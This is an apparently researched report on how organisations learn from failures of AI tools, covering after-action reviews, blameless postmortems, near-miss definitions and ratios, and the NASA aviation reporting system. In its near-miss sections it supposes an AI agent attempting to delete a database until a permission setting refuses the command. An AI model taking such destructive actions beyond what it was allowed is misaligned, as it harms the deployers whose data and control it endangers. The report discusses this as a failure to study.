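Language models could help with one complaint from NASA's managers, that they couldn't find the right lesson. Ishihara, Shetye and colleagues (2026) point out in *AMPLIFY* that a keyword search for "stall speed" can miss a passage about "minimum stalling speed". They built a tool at NASA that searches by meaning and has a language model write an answer from the passages it retrieves. In a test on a few hundred pages of aviation documents, the tool's answers were factually correct and it ranked the most useful passages first. But it retrieved only 70% of the relevant material. It also scored 0.75 for how far its answers stayed within the retrieved passages, so a reader still needs to open the source. The documents were mostly official procedures, which people write more carefully than notes about failures.

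Searching the records when someone asks a question also addresses two weaknesses of language models used alone. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) notes that such models lack information from recent incident bulletins and that a safety engineer can't trace their recommendations to a source.

NASA staff have tried similar tools on the lessons database. In *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned*, Bell, chief knowledge officer at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, presents search tools, summaries, a chatbot and comics made from the database's entries. In one example, ChatGPT turns a lesson on tracking software requirements into a story that begins "Once upon a time in the vast cosmos". The presentation gives no evidence that any of these tools led a manager to apply a lesson.

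Easy access to records of past failures can make an investigator less effective. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 200 simulated software incidents to diagnose and repair in sequence. They compared four arrangements, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the agent had from past incidents | Incidents it diagnosed and repaired |
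|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.7% |
| The five most similar past records, chosen by text similarity | 59.4% |
| All past records, from which the agent chose after reading summaries | 31.8% |
| Short playbooks distilled from past incidents | 65.4% |

Similarity search sometimes returned incidents with the same symptoms but a different cause. The agent that chose its own records did far worse. Once it found an early match that looked relevant, it tended to keep pursuing that explanation even when later evidence supported a different one. It also spent more time reading as the number of records grew.

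Chance could account for the small differences between the other three arrangements. The playbooks had a clearer benefit for speed. In a separate test on faults of a kind the agent had met before, they cut the median repair time from 584 seconds to 282 but did not increase the share of incidents solved. The faults were artificial, and newer models may be better at rejecting a false lead. But people also anchor on familiar explanations. A claims manager who reads that an update ruined the last summariser may blame an update when the actual cause is that the files have got longer.

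Ghosh and colleagues reached a similar view from real incidents. They warn that a full incident report mixes what people knew at the time with what they worked out later, and can bias an agent towards diagnosing the same cause again. Their system reduces each reviewed incident to a short entry with its scope, symptoms, cause and the evidence that distinguishes it from similar cases. Service owners add the diagnostic checks they use, and a person must approve every change to this shared knowledge.

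At Meta, in teams whose specialists had written such checks for the system, staff took about 52% less time to get from detecting an incident to mitigating it when they used the system. In teams without such checks, the reduction was between zero and 10%. These figures come from comparing incidents rather than from an experiment, so staffing or the kind of incident may explain part of the difference. Even with this help, the system identified the exact cause in only 45% of the cases the researchers could score.

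A search tool also depends on someone deciding to search. Li and colleagues' system avoids this by running small programs that watch for known symptoms and bring up the matching playbook. When GAO did its audit, long before language models, the US Department of Energy was already sending staff automatic emails about important lessons, while NASA relied on its managers to look for them. The insurer could attach its closing record to the form that staff must fill in to buy an AI tool, so that whoever next proposes a summariser has to read it.

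## After-action reviews

An *after-action review* is a structured discussion in which the people involved go over what they intended, what happened, why, and what to change. One such review would have produced most of the insurer's closing record. Holding it in the third month, instead of after the ninth, might also have saved the tool.

### How the US Army does it

Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, dates the method to the mid-1970s, when the Army wanted to capture lessons from simulated battles. Line officers took about a decade to accept it. Participants work through four questions in order:

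1. What did we mean to do?
2. What happened?
3. Why?
4. What will we change next time, and what will we keep?

Army guidelines give a quarter of the time to the first two questions, a quarter to the third and half to the fourth. Garvin notes that many groups outside the Army go straight to the causes and then argue endlessly because they never agreed on the goal or the facts.

According to the U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), everyone in a squad or platoon attends its review, while larger units may send only leaders and other key people. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force also explains that side's plan, which helps the unit see why it won or lost. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's about two hours.

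The facilitator asks open questions and doesn't tell people what they did well or badly. If someone's mistake comes up, the guide recommends using a role, such as "the platoon leader", instead of the person's name. At the end, the facilitator leaves so the unit can talk in private. Officers sometimes lead reviews of their own units, but Garvin reports that most Army experts prefer someone with less at stake.

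At the Army's training centres, about 600 observers shadow an exercise of 3,000 to 4,000 people, while sensors and cameras record where vehicles went and who hit what. This evidence settles most arguments about the facts. In the field, soldiers have to rely mostly on their combined memories, so they try to hold the review the same day.

Observers note the time of each event as they watch. During the review, one member writes down what to keep doing and what to improve, and the group names someone to make each change. Mistakes people admit stay out of their personnel evaluations. The lessons can also be shared beyond the group, and the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) describes newer guidance that stresses recording them to benefit the whole Army.

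### The blameless postmortem

Software companies hold a similar review after an outage. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, its causes, the response and the follow-up. In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted correctly on the information they had. Senior engineers check the draft, and the finished document goes into a collection that other teams can search.

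The Army's review mainly benefits the people in the room, whereas a postmortem is also for people who were not there. The two also start differently. The Army schedules reviews before an exercise begins and holds them even if everything goes well. Google's teams write a postmortem when something has gone wrong, and they agree on the triggers in advance. Common ones are:

- downtime or worse service that users can see, beyond a set threshold;
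- any loss of data;
- a step by the engineer on call, such as undoing a release;
- a fix that takes longer than a set time;
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person found the problem.

Anyone with a stake in an event can also request a postmortem. At the insurer, the first trigger could have applied if the department had set a threshold for omissions. The last trigger certainly applied, because handlers noticed the gaps without an alert, but a handler would have had to tell someone. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures.

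### Do reviews improve performance?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, find that after-action reviews improve performance. Both express the benefit as *d*, the difference between average performance with and without a review, divided by the standard deviation.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies and found an average d of 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 107 effect sizes from 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a d of 0.79. The two probably share many studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

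Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result, a d of 0.67, as a 25% improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to the 75th, and all their other percentages fit the same conversion. The 25% is therefore a gain of 25 percentile points, not 25% fewer mistakes or 25% faster work.

Six of the 46 samples came from real work, and the other 40 used simulated tasks. The effect in the six was a moderate 0.56. But many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random, so some of the teams that held reviews might have done better without them. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies that draws on Keiser and Arthur, finds that most of the research comes from the military and healthcare, and that most of the rigorous studies were done in training.

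The evidence on how to run a review is less settled. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect size (d) of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. QIC-WD reports that reviews of a team's performance work better when the team leads itself. It also reports that objective records such as video make reviews more effective, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found little difference. The case for records is strong for an AI tool regardless of these findings, because people can't recall omissions they didn't notice.

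A team in a simulator usually sees how each attempt turned out, tries again soon and can correct most of its own mistakes. Claims handlers work alone on files that differ, seldom learn that a summary misled them and can't retrain the model. A review would probably make handlers better at spotting gaps. The studies give much less reason to think it would get a faulty tool repaired, or that anyone would remember the lesson two years later, because most measured people's performance soon after the review.

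### When no event sets off a review

The insurer's main difficulty is that nothing would have prompted it to hold a review. A slow rise in omissions has no obvious start or end, so nobody calls a meeting about it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli define a debrief as covering a specific event and exclude general discussions of how a team is doing, so their results don't apply to a general conversation about how well the tool is working. The Army can hold a review when each exercise ends, but claims handling is continuous, so the department needs something else to prompt one.

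The department could hold a review every three months, whatever the figures show. *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005) suggests monthly or quarterly reviews for picking out exceptions in large amounts of operational data and finding their causes. An hour-long meeting of ten people would take ten hours of staff time a quarter, whereas by the end the insurer was losing 100 hours a month to rereading. A fixed date works even if nobody has noticed a problem. But managers can easily cancel a meeting that seems unnecessary, and a decline that starts the day after one review may not be discussed until the next.

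**An error budget.** Software teams often agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and act once they have used it up. The insurer's limit of 5% allows 15 omissions in the 300 summaries it checks each quarter, and the 16th would set off a review. If the checks found four omissions in the first month and six in each of the next two, the 16th would turn up in the third month. Real counts vary by chance, so the rule needs some care:

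| Rule for calling a review | Chance of a review in a quarter if the true rate is 4% | Chance if it is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 omissions in any month's 100 checks | 51% | 91% |
| More than 15 omissions in the quarter's 300 checks | 15% | 72% |

The monthly rule catches more declines, but it would trigger a needless meeting in half of all quarters, and people would soon stop taking it seriously. The quarterly rule misses a true rate of 6% more than 25% of the time, although it would miss it two quarters in a row only about 8% of the time. Both rules cover only what somebody counts, and rereading would not count against this budget, so the department would need a second limit, perhaps on the share of files that handlers open after reading the summary.

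**A review when the pilot ends.** An organisation can refuse to extend a tool until the team has reviewed its pilot. Managers will probably hold this review, because the next payment depends on it. At the insurer, a review after a one-month pilot would have found a rate of 4% and a satisfied department. It would still have been the best time to write down the target and to measure how many facts handlers miss without the tool, while some of them were working without it. Those who championed the pilot will want it to pass, so someone else should lead the review.

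A fixed date is the best basis for scheduling a review because nobody has to detect a failure first. The group can meet sooner if failures exceed an error budget. It should discuss particular files rather than general impressions. Placing each incomplete summary next to its file gives people a specific event to review, even though no single omission would have justified a meeting.

### One review at the insurer

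Suppose the insurer's budget runs out in the third month and the department holds a one-hour review. Six handlers attend, along with the person who runs the monthly check, the tool's owner and whoever deals with the provider. Someone from another department leads the review. The group has the business case, the check results, the 16 incomplete summaries with their files, and a team-wide count of how often handlers opened a file after reading its summary.

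| Question | What people bring | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| What did we mean to do? | The business case: decide claims from the summary, with omissions in at most 5% | Some handlers thought they had to check the file anyway, and nobody knows how many facts they miss without the tool |
| What happened? | 4 omissions in 100 checks before the update and 12 in 200 after it; handlers open 70% of files, up from 20% | Both the omissions and the rereading |
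| Why? | Handlers' accounts of the last file they reread; one handler's private instruction | Handlers reread because summaries misled them, and the instruction prevents some of the omissions |
| What will we change? | Proposals from everyone | A short list of changes, each with a name and a date |

The department will learn most of what it needs to know from the second question. The tool saved 300 hours of reading a month when handlers opened 20% of the files, but it saves only 50 now that they open 70%. The tool's owner probably doesn't know this yet. The facilitator will learn more by asking "What did you do after you read this summary?" than by asking who has been rereading files.

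Nobody at the insurer's review can fully answer the third question, because it has no equivalent of the opposing commander in the Army's reviews, who can explain what happened on the other side. The handlers can explain why they reread, and the check results show more omissions after the update. But only the provider knows whether it changed the model or the way it serves the model, whether the fault affects every request or only some, and whether other customers have complained. Anthropic's published postmortems of 2025 and 2026, in which the company reviews failures of its own AI, describe causes that no customer could have found, such as requests that went to the wrong servers.

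The group can still narrow down the cause by rerunning some old files through the tool. It can also give the provider the dates, counts and a few examples without claimants' details, and ask what changed that week.

That leaves half an hour for the fourth question. The tool's owner adds the private instruction to everyone's prompt. The person who runs the check starts recording which files are long and collects a fixed set of old files for future tests. The provider's contact sends the questions by Friday.

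### Deciding whether two failures are the same kind

The group also has to decide whether its 16 omissions are one problem or several. It may fix one and think it has fixed them all if it lumps them together, but it will end up with 16 fixes if it treats each as unique.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, a paper on how long a developer should test an AI system before release, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give a useful rule for deciding whether two failures are the same kind. They instructed the model that labelled failures to treat two as the same kind if the same concrete fix would have detected or prevented both, and as different kinds otherwise.

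The word "concrete" rules out advice such as "be more careful", which would appear to cover everything. Li and colleagues set three conditions for a fix:

- It names a specific check, comparison, required document or gate.
- Two engineers who read the description would build mechanisms that work the same way.
- Someone can say what evidence would show that people applied it, and what would show that they skipped it.

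Suppose seven of the insurer's omissions are of earlier claims, six are of medical reports, and the other three have nothing in common. An instruction to list earlier claims would prevent the first seven and none of the six, so the two groups are different kinds of omission. But a form with required headings for earlier claims and medical reports might prevent all 13, which would make them one kind.

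The answer therefore depends on which fix the group considers, and a broad enough fix makes every failure look alike. Having a second person read every file would catch nearly all the omissions but leave little reason to use the tool. The group should name the narrowest fix it would be willing to adopt, then test its guess by adding the instruction and running the 16 files again. If the earlier claims appear but the medical reports are still missing, the group has two kinds of failure.

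The same grouping gives a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method that Li and colleagues improve on, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. With three one-off omissions in 300 checks, the chance that the next summary contains a new kind is about 1%. Li and colleagues found much more variety in real coding sessions. Grouping failure descriptions by similarity gave them 538 kinds in about 5,000 sessions. As they sampled more sessions, the chance that the next one would contain a new kind fell slowly, from about 15% to below 10%. A department that uses an AI agent for many different tasks should expect to keep finding new problems in its reviews.

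### Hindsight, blame and paperwork

Once people know that a summary left out a doctor's report, the gap seems obvious, and they may decide that the handler should have caught it. The rule about judging people by the information they had helps, but it is hard to follow from memory. Darling and colleagues describe a better safeguard, used by the Army brigade that plays the enemy in training exercises. Before each action, its leaders state what they expect to happen, so they can later compare the result with a prediction made beforehand. The insurer could write down one expectation for each change it makes to the tool. The facilitator could also mix the 16 incomplete summaries with 16 complete ones and ask the handlers which they would trust. If the handlers can't tell them apart, telling them to pay more attention won't help.

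Blame is harder to remove. A handler who decided a claim from a bad summary has a reason to keep quiet, and so does one who broke a rule by rereading. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer received two bonuses from colleagues for undoing it quickly, and applause from an audience that included the company's founders. People who see that are more likely to admit mistakes than people who have only read a policy. The Army's candour comes partly from pressure, though. One officer told Garvin that hiding a fact had recently been "death to your career". The insurer must also correct any underpaid claims, which it can do from a list that doesn't name the handlers.

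The most serious objection to after-action reviews is that they produce paperwork but no change. Darling and colleagues studied more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies and found that few had learned much from their reviews. At a large manufacturer, a team met to review the latest failure of a project that had already broken down twice. After several hours, the leader realised with horror that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes as before. Project managers at a telecom company added so many new checks after their reviews that the checks began to cause delays. At a public agency, team leaders were supposed to fill in a questionnaire at the end of projects that had run for years, but few did, and their answers were often too positive to be useful. NASA's managers also neglected written lessons. *A Better Approach to After-Action Reviews* (2023) still describes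 many companies' reviews as a formality.

The brigade that plays the enemy counts a lesson as learned only when its soldiers have changed what they do and seen that the change works. Its leaders expect most first attempts at a lesson to be incomplete or wrong, so they hold frequent short reviews and retest each idea. After adding the new instruction to the prompt, someone at the insurer would still have to confirm in the next monthly check that earlier claims now appear in the summaries, and remove the instruction if it makes no difference.

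The brigade's record is weaker evidence than it looks, because although it nearly always beats larger and better-equipped opponents, it fights on its home ground every month. Darling, Parry and Moore were consultants, and Moore had once commanded the brigade. Their account of how reviews fail is more convincing than their account of why the brigade wins, because the failures are ordinary. An organisation that doesn't intend to follow up on a review would do better not to hold one.

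Even a well-run review covers only the insurer's own experience. Its few hundred checks can't rule out chance, and if the new instruction works, the department may blame its old prompt even if the update caused the same trouble for every customer. To tell whether the prompt or the update was at fault, the department would need to know what other organisations saw after the same update.

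## What a near miss is and whether it predicts harm

Near-miss reporting collects reports of small events from many people, whereas an after-action review draws on what one team already knows. People hope these reports will reveal a serious problem before it hurts anyone, but that works only if near misses are related to the harm they want to prevent.

### Luck or a safeguard

Researchers disagree about whether an event counts as a near miss when luck prevented the harm. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. *Incident Reporting*, Wald and Shojania's review of hospital practice, does nearly the opposite, calling an error that somebody catches a near miss and an error that does no damage by luck a "no harm event". By that definition, if a patient has a history of severe reactions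 to penicillin, stopping a penicillin order in time is a near miss, while giving a related antibiotic that happens to cause no reaction is a no harm event. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) counts both as near misses.

The choice of definition changes how one would classify some ordinary AI failures.

| Event | What prevented harm | Dillon and Tinsley | Wald and Shojania |
|---|---|---|---|
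| An editor who checks every reference finds one that a chatbot invented | A safeguard | Not a near miss | Near miss |
| A permission setting refuses an AI agent's command to delete a database | A safeguard | Not a near miss | Near miss |
| A clinician reads the patient's notes and overrides a wrong alert | A person's judgement | Not a near miss | Near miss |
| A chatbot gives an employee the wrong deadline for a claim, and the employee never files one | Luck | Near miss | No harm event |

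Small changes in the details can change these answers. An editor who looks up only the references that seem odd may have been lucky that this one had a misspelt name. A clinician who overrides nearly every alert without reading it was lucky to be right this time. If the employee asked out of curiosity and had nothing to claim, the wrong answer could not have hurt anyone.

If a system attempted 100 mistaken deletions, a permission setting that covers every deletion would stop them all. If it invented 100 references, an editor who checks one reference in five would catch about 20 and print the other 80, so catching any particular one depends a lot on luck.

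In the first three cases the AI failed and something else worked. The Institute of Medicine wants hospitals to learn about both the failures and the successes, because informal rescues by staff often prevent harm. A report should therefore record what went wrong and what stopped it. An entry that reads "Deletion refused" shows that the permission setting worked, but a company whose agents have wider permissions also needs to know that the agent tried to delete something.

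### Why most quiet underperformance is not a near miss

Most quiet underperformance is a change in a rate, like the insurer's rise in omissions, so there is no single event to report. The hours handlers lost to rereading are not a near miss either, because nobody averted that loss.

Omissions that handlers catch in time qualify as near misses, but a count of them, like any log that users keep, depends on how many files people open. Such records can hide a decline in the tool's performance when handlers trust it and check few files, or exaggerate one when they distrust it and check many. Suppose the insurer's handlers reported every omission they found. If they went from rereading 20% of the files to rereading all of them while actual omissions rose from 40 to 60 a month, the monthly count would rise from about eight to 60.

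### Three premises

The argument for studying near misses anyway rests on three premises:

- Near misses are far more common than harm, so an organisation can learn from them sooner.
- They have the same causes as harm.
- Removing those causes prevents harm.

Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, applies this reasoning to AI and argues that learning how somebody prevented a serious incident would help avoid future ones. Wei and Heim also favour reporting AI near misses, provided that AI failures occur in roughly the same proportions as those in healthcare and other industries.

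### How common near misses are

The best-known ratio comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, could not find the data behind Heinrich's ratio. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition, said he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. The description of the 330 accidents changed between editions without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, 28 years after the first, was the first to mention a study of more than 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's own ratio, over 4,500 of those would have injured nobody, and Heinrich admitted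 that hardly any records of such accidents existed. Manuele doubts that such a database ever existed.

Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official as major, and most of these were not even fractures. People who quote the ratio often take the one major injury to be a death. One ratio also cannot fit every kind of accident. Manuele points out that if it did, a builder who fell from the tenth floor would have a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

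Later studies found quite different ratios. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) reports that Bird examined more than 1.7 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 incidents without visible damage for each serious injury. Skiba's figures from West Germany suggest 70,000 near accidents for each death.

Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. That estimate comes from Wald and Shojania, who give a range of 3 to 300 times and include no-harm events in it.

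The definition makes a great difference to the result. *In-Hospital Patient Safety Events, Healthcare Costs and Utilization* covers 14,181 reports from one academic medical centre over six years. Among them were 1,598 near misses, 8,301 no harm events and 4,102 events with some harm, of which 100 involved severe harm or death. The same reports therefore support any of these ratios:

| What one counts | For each event with any harm | For each event with severe harm or death |
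|---|---|---|
| Near misses that somebody caught | 0.4 | 16 |
| Near misses and no harm events | 2.4 | 99 |

Ratios like these also depend on what staff report. *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital* describes 200 incidents reported at a South African hospital, of which 72.5% involved harm and only 9.5% were near misses, the reverse of the pattern in Heinrich's triangle. Under-reporting is a likely reason. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* presents a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. Of the 1,551 who had seen at least one near miss in the past year, only 30.8% had formally reported one.

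It is safe to assume that near misses greatly outnumber cases of serious harm, but no particular ratio is reliable, especially one borrowed from another industry.

### Whether they share causes with harm

Even a reliable ratio would not show whether the events share causes, because a factory could have 300 slips for every electrocution without the two being connected. Wright finds that many researchers missed this point, some by taking a stable ratio as proof of common causes and others by taking an unstable one as disproof.

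In 1931 Heinrich published a chart in which accidents with major, minor and no injuries had similar causes. But he gave each accident only one cause, and the chart disappeared from later editions. The 1980 edition instead reported that causes differed with severity. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost no temporary total disabilities. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because "handling materials" describes what people were doing rather than why it went wrong.

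Wright ran a better test on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Some had killed or injured people, some had caused damage, and the rest were near misses. Wright assigned them 750 causes from a list of 21 and compared how often each cause appeared at each level of severity. Only three causes differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. Wright calls this qualified support for the idea that near misses and harmful incidents share the same causes, which seems right. With so few incidents for 21 causes, the study could easily have missed real differences, and the investigations varied in depth and purpose.

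Other tests also give partial support:

- Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied trains that had passed a stop signal on Dutch railways. They found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.
- Kaplan and colleagues compared near misses with actual events in 371 reports on blood transfusion, as Wright recounts. Causes did not differ significantly where the actual or potential harm was serious or minor, but they did where there was no ill effect.
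- Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, analysed 16 serious near misses in French aviation. The number and organisational level of the contributing factors fitted the idea of common causes, but the way the factors influenced each other may have differed.

The premise is most convincing in a narrow form, which Wright attributes to the safety researcher Andrew Hale. In this form, near misses share causes with serious accidents if they belong to the same type of event and could have become serious. At a Dutch chemical plant, Hale found that nearly all the injuries that kept people off work happened during activities like walking around or using the stairs. The plant can learn how to prevent falls from those injuries, but not how to prevent chemical leaks.

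Near misses can also differ from harmful errors even when the causes are the same. The Institute of Medicine describes a study of medication errors in which modest and massive overdoses had a similar underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about the medicine. The modest overdoses were more likely to do harm because staff were more likely to give them. A collection of near misses will therefore contain too many glaring errors and too few plausible ones.

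### Whether removing small failures prevents large ones

*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) used 13 years of records from more than 25,000 workplaces. Workplaces with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time, and the link was weaker for milder incidents. This is good evidence that minor incidents can be a warning. It doesn't show that preventing them prevents deaths, because a dangerous workplace could have more of both.

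Manuele argues that reducing small incidents often doesn't reduce serious ones. US workers' compensation claims fell between 1999 and 2003, but claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. Manuele also quotes a bulletin from the risk-management company DNV, which observed that managing small incidents effectively reduces them, while the rate of major accidents stays the same or even rises slightly.

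The compensation figures rule out serious injuries falling at the same rate as minor ones, but some of the same measures may still reduce both. According to the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, the frequency of injuries in the US fell by 80% over 40 years and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%, which is also consistent with that possibility. But much else changed in American workplaces over those decades, so neither set of figures can show what caused the fall.

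### Reading a near miss as good news

Near misses can also make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers judge them as successes. In one of their experiments, all participants saw data on past failures, and some also received a paragraph about near misses. The extra paragraph made people feel less at risk and choose the riskier option more often.

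Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a sign of resilience, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Airlines have more experience with near misses than almost anyone, and a long-established system for reporting them. But in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that US airlines improved only after some kinds of near miss. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines attended to the kinds that had led to accidents before, such as fires on board or ice on the wings. They gave less attention to kinds that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

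Most AI near misses are more like the rolling aircraft than the fire. A handler who has caught ten omissions may conclude that handlers always catch them, and a manager may give an agent more to do because the permission setting worked. The wording of a report could help here. "We would have underpaid this household by €3,000 if the handler had trusted the summary" is less reassuring than "Handler found the earlier claim in the file."

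### What carries over to general-purpose models

The premise about frequency almost certainly holds for general-purpose models. People use them constantly for things that hardly matter, so a fault will usually show up many times before it appears somewhere dangerous.

The premise that minor and serious failures share causes may hold better for AI than for factories, because the same trained model is used for both trivial and serious tasks. In Wright's railway example, a driver who passes a stop signal endangers nobody if the track layout keeps other trains away, but the same mistake, made for the same reason, could kill people elsewhere. Similarly, a model that overlooks facts in the middle of long documents might omit a complaint about bins from the minutes of a residents' meeting and a drug allergy from a hospital summary.

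However, this argument concerns only why the model makes the error. Whether the error harms anyone also depends on the deployer's instructions, the checks and how much people trust the output, all of which may differ completely between the residents and the hospital. A provider may also have trained the model to handle medical text more carefully. Hale's point about stairs and leaks still applies, so a thousand reports of incomplete summaries would be little help in predicting whether an agent will try to delete a database.

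The pattern with overdoses is probably a bigger problem for AI than for medicine, because modest errors are hard to notice in fluent text. An editor will notice a citation of a nonexistent book sooner than a citation of a real book for a claim it doesn't contain. If a provider fixed only the faults that users caught, its model might make fewer obvious mistakes but just as many harmful ones, and the near-miss count would still improve.

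AI's one advantage in prevention is that a provider can correct a fault in a model once for everyone who uses it, whereas a factory has to put a guard on each machine separately. There is no good evidence yet on how often such a correction reduces harm.

Researchers could settle part of this by experiment, because they can run the same model as often as they like, whereas they can't send the same driver past the same signal thousands of times. They could have the model summarize meeting notes and medical files of equal length, with the same number of important facts in each, and compare how often it leaves one out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between omission rates of 4% and 6%, they would need about 1,900 summaries of each kind. If the rates matched, a fault that people noticed in meeting notes would be reasonable evidence of a similar risk in hospitals.

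Researchers would need records from deployers to find out whether near misses predict harm. Each record would have to give the model version, what went wrong, what stopped it and how many times the organisation had used the model. The people who classify the causes shouldn't know how the event ended. Serious events are too rare for one organisation to do this alone. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* reports 37 serious events among 27,315 that concerned patients, over three years. At that rate, collecting 100 serious events would take about eight years, and an AI provider would have replaced its model many times by then.

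With records from many deployers, researchers could also test whether fixing the faults behind near misses prevents harm. When a provider fixes a fault, some deployers update immediately and others stay on the old version for a while. If those that updated had fewer near misses than the others but just as much harm, the reports would have led the provider to fix the wrong thing.

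## Near-miss reporting systems

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives this crash as the reason for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected accounts of near misses and hazards in American aviation since April 1976.

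Proposals for reporting AI near misses often start from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up after TWA Flight 514 hit a Virginia mountain in 1974. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding a similar approach clearance. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Similarly, if one insurer finds an error in the model it uses to summarise claims, a second insurer using the same model may not hear about it, though much less is at stake.

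### One report through the aviation system

A pilot who drops 500 feet below the assigned altitude, notices the mistake and climbs back may have broken a federal rule, even though nobody gets hurt. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine the pilot or suspend their certificate, which gives the pilot a good reason not to report the mistake.

US pilots report near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots or airlines. The FAA launched its reporting programme in April 1975 and agreed that August to let NASA handle the reports. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021), the FAA expected to receive more information if a third party protected people's identities. NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from also working for the FAA or an airline.

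The form takes about half an hour to fill in and has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail, and NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

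The pilot should keep that strip. If the FAA hears about the lost altitude some other way, perhaps from the controller, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
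- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Reporting a mistake that nobody else noticed gives a pilot no legal benefit, but the pilot can't be sure that nobody noticed, so reporting works rather like insurance. The FAA acknowledges that some people report mainly to reduce their own blame, though it thinks this is becoming less common.

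If the report reveals a hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever could remove it. NASA can't order the recipients to act, but they often do. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. After another, an FAA office arranged to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. NASA also uses reports in research and a monthly newsletter, and puts a selection in a public database.

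The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. NASA has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates up to 126,000 aviation reports for that year, with about 107,000 forwarded from airlines' internal reporting systems rather than sent directly by pilots. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. An AI version could not expect to match that cost at first, because few claims departments have an internal system that could forward reports.

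NASA credits the ASRS with contributing to several improvements, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical moments of a flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The evidence for the system is therefore respectable, but it consists of hazards that people found and fixed rather than a measured fall in crashes.

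### Railways and nuclear plants

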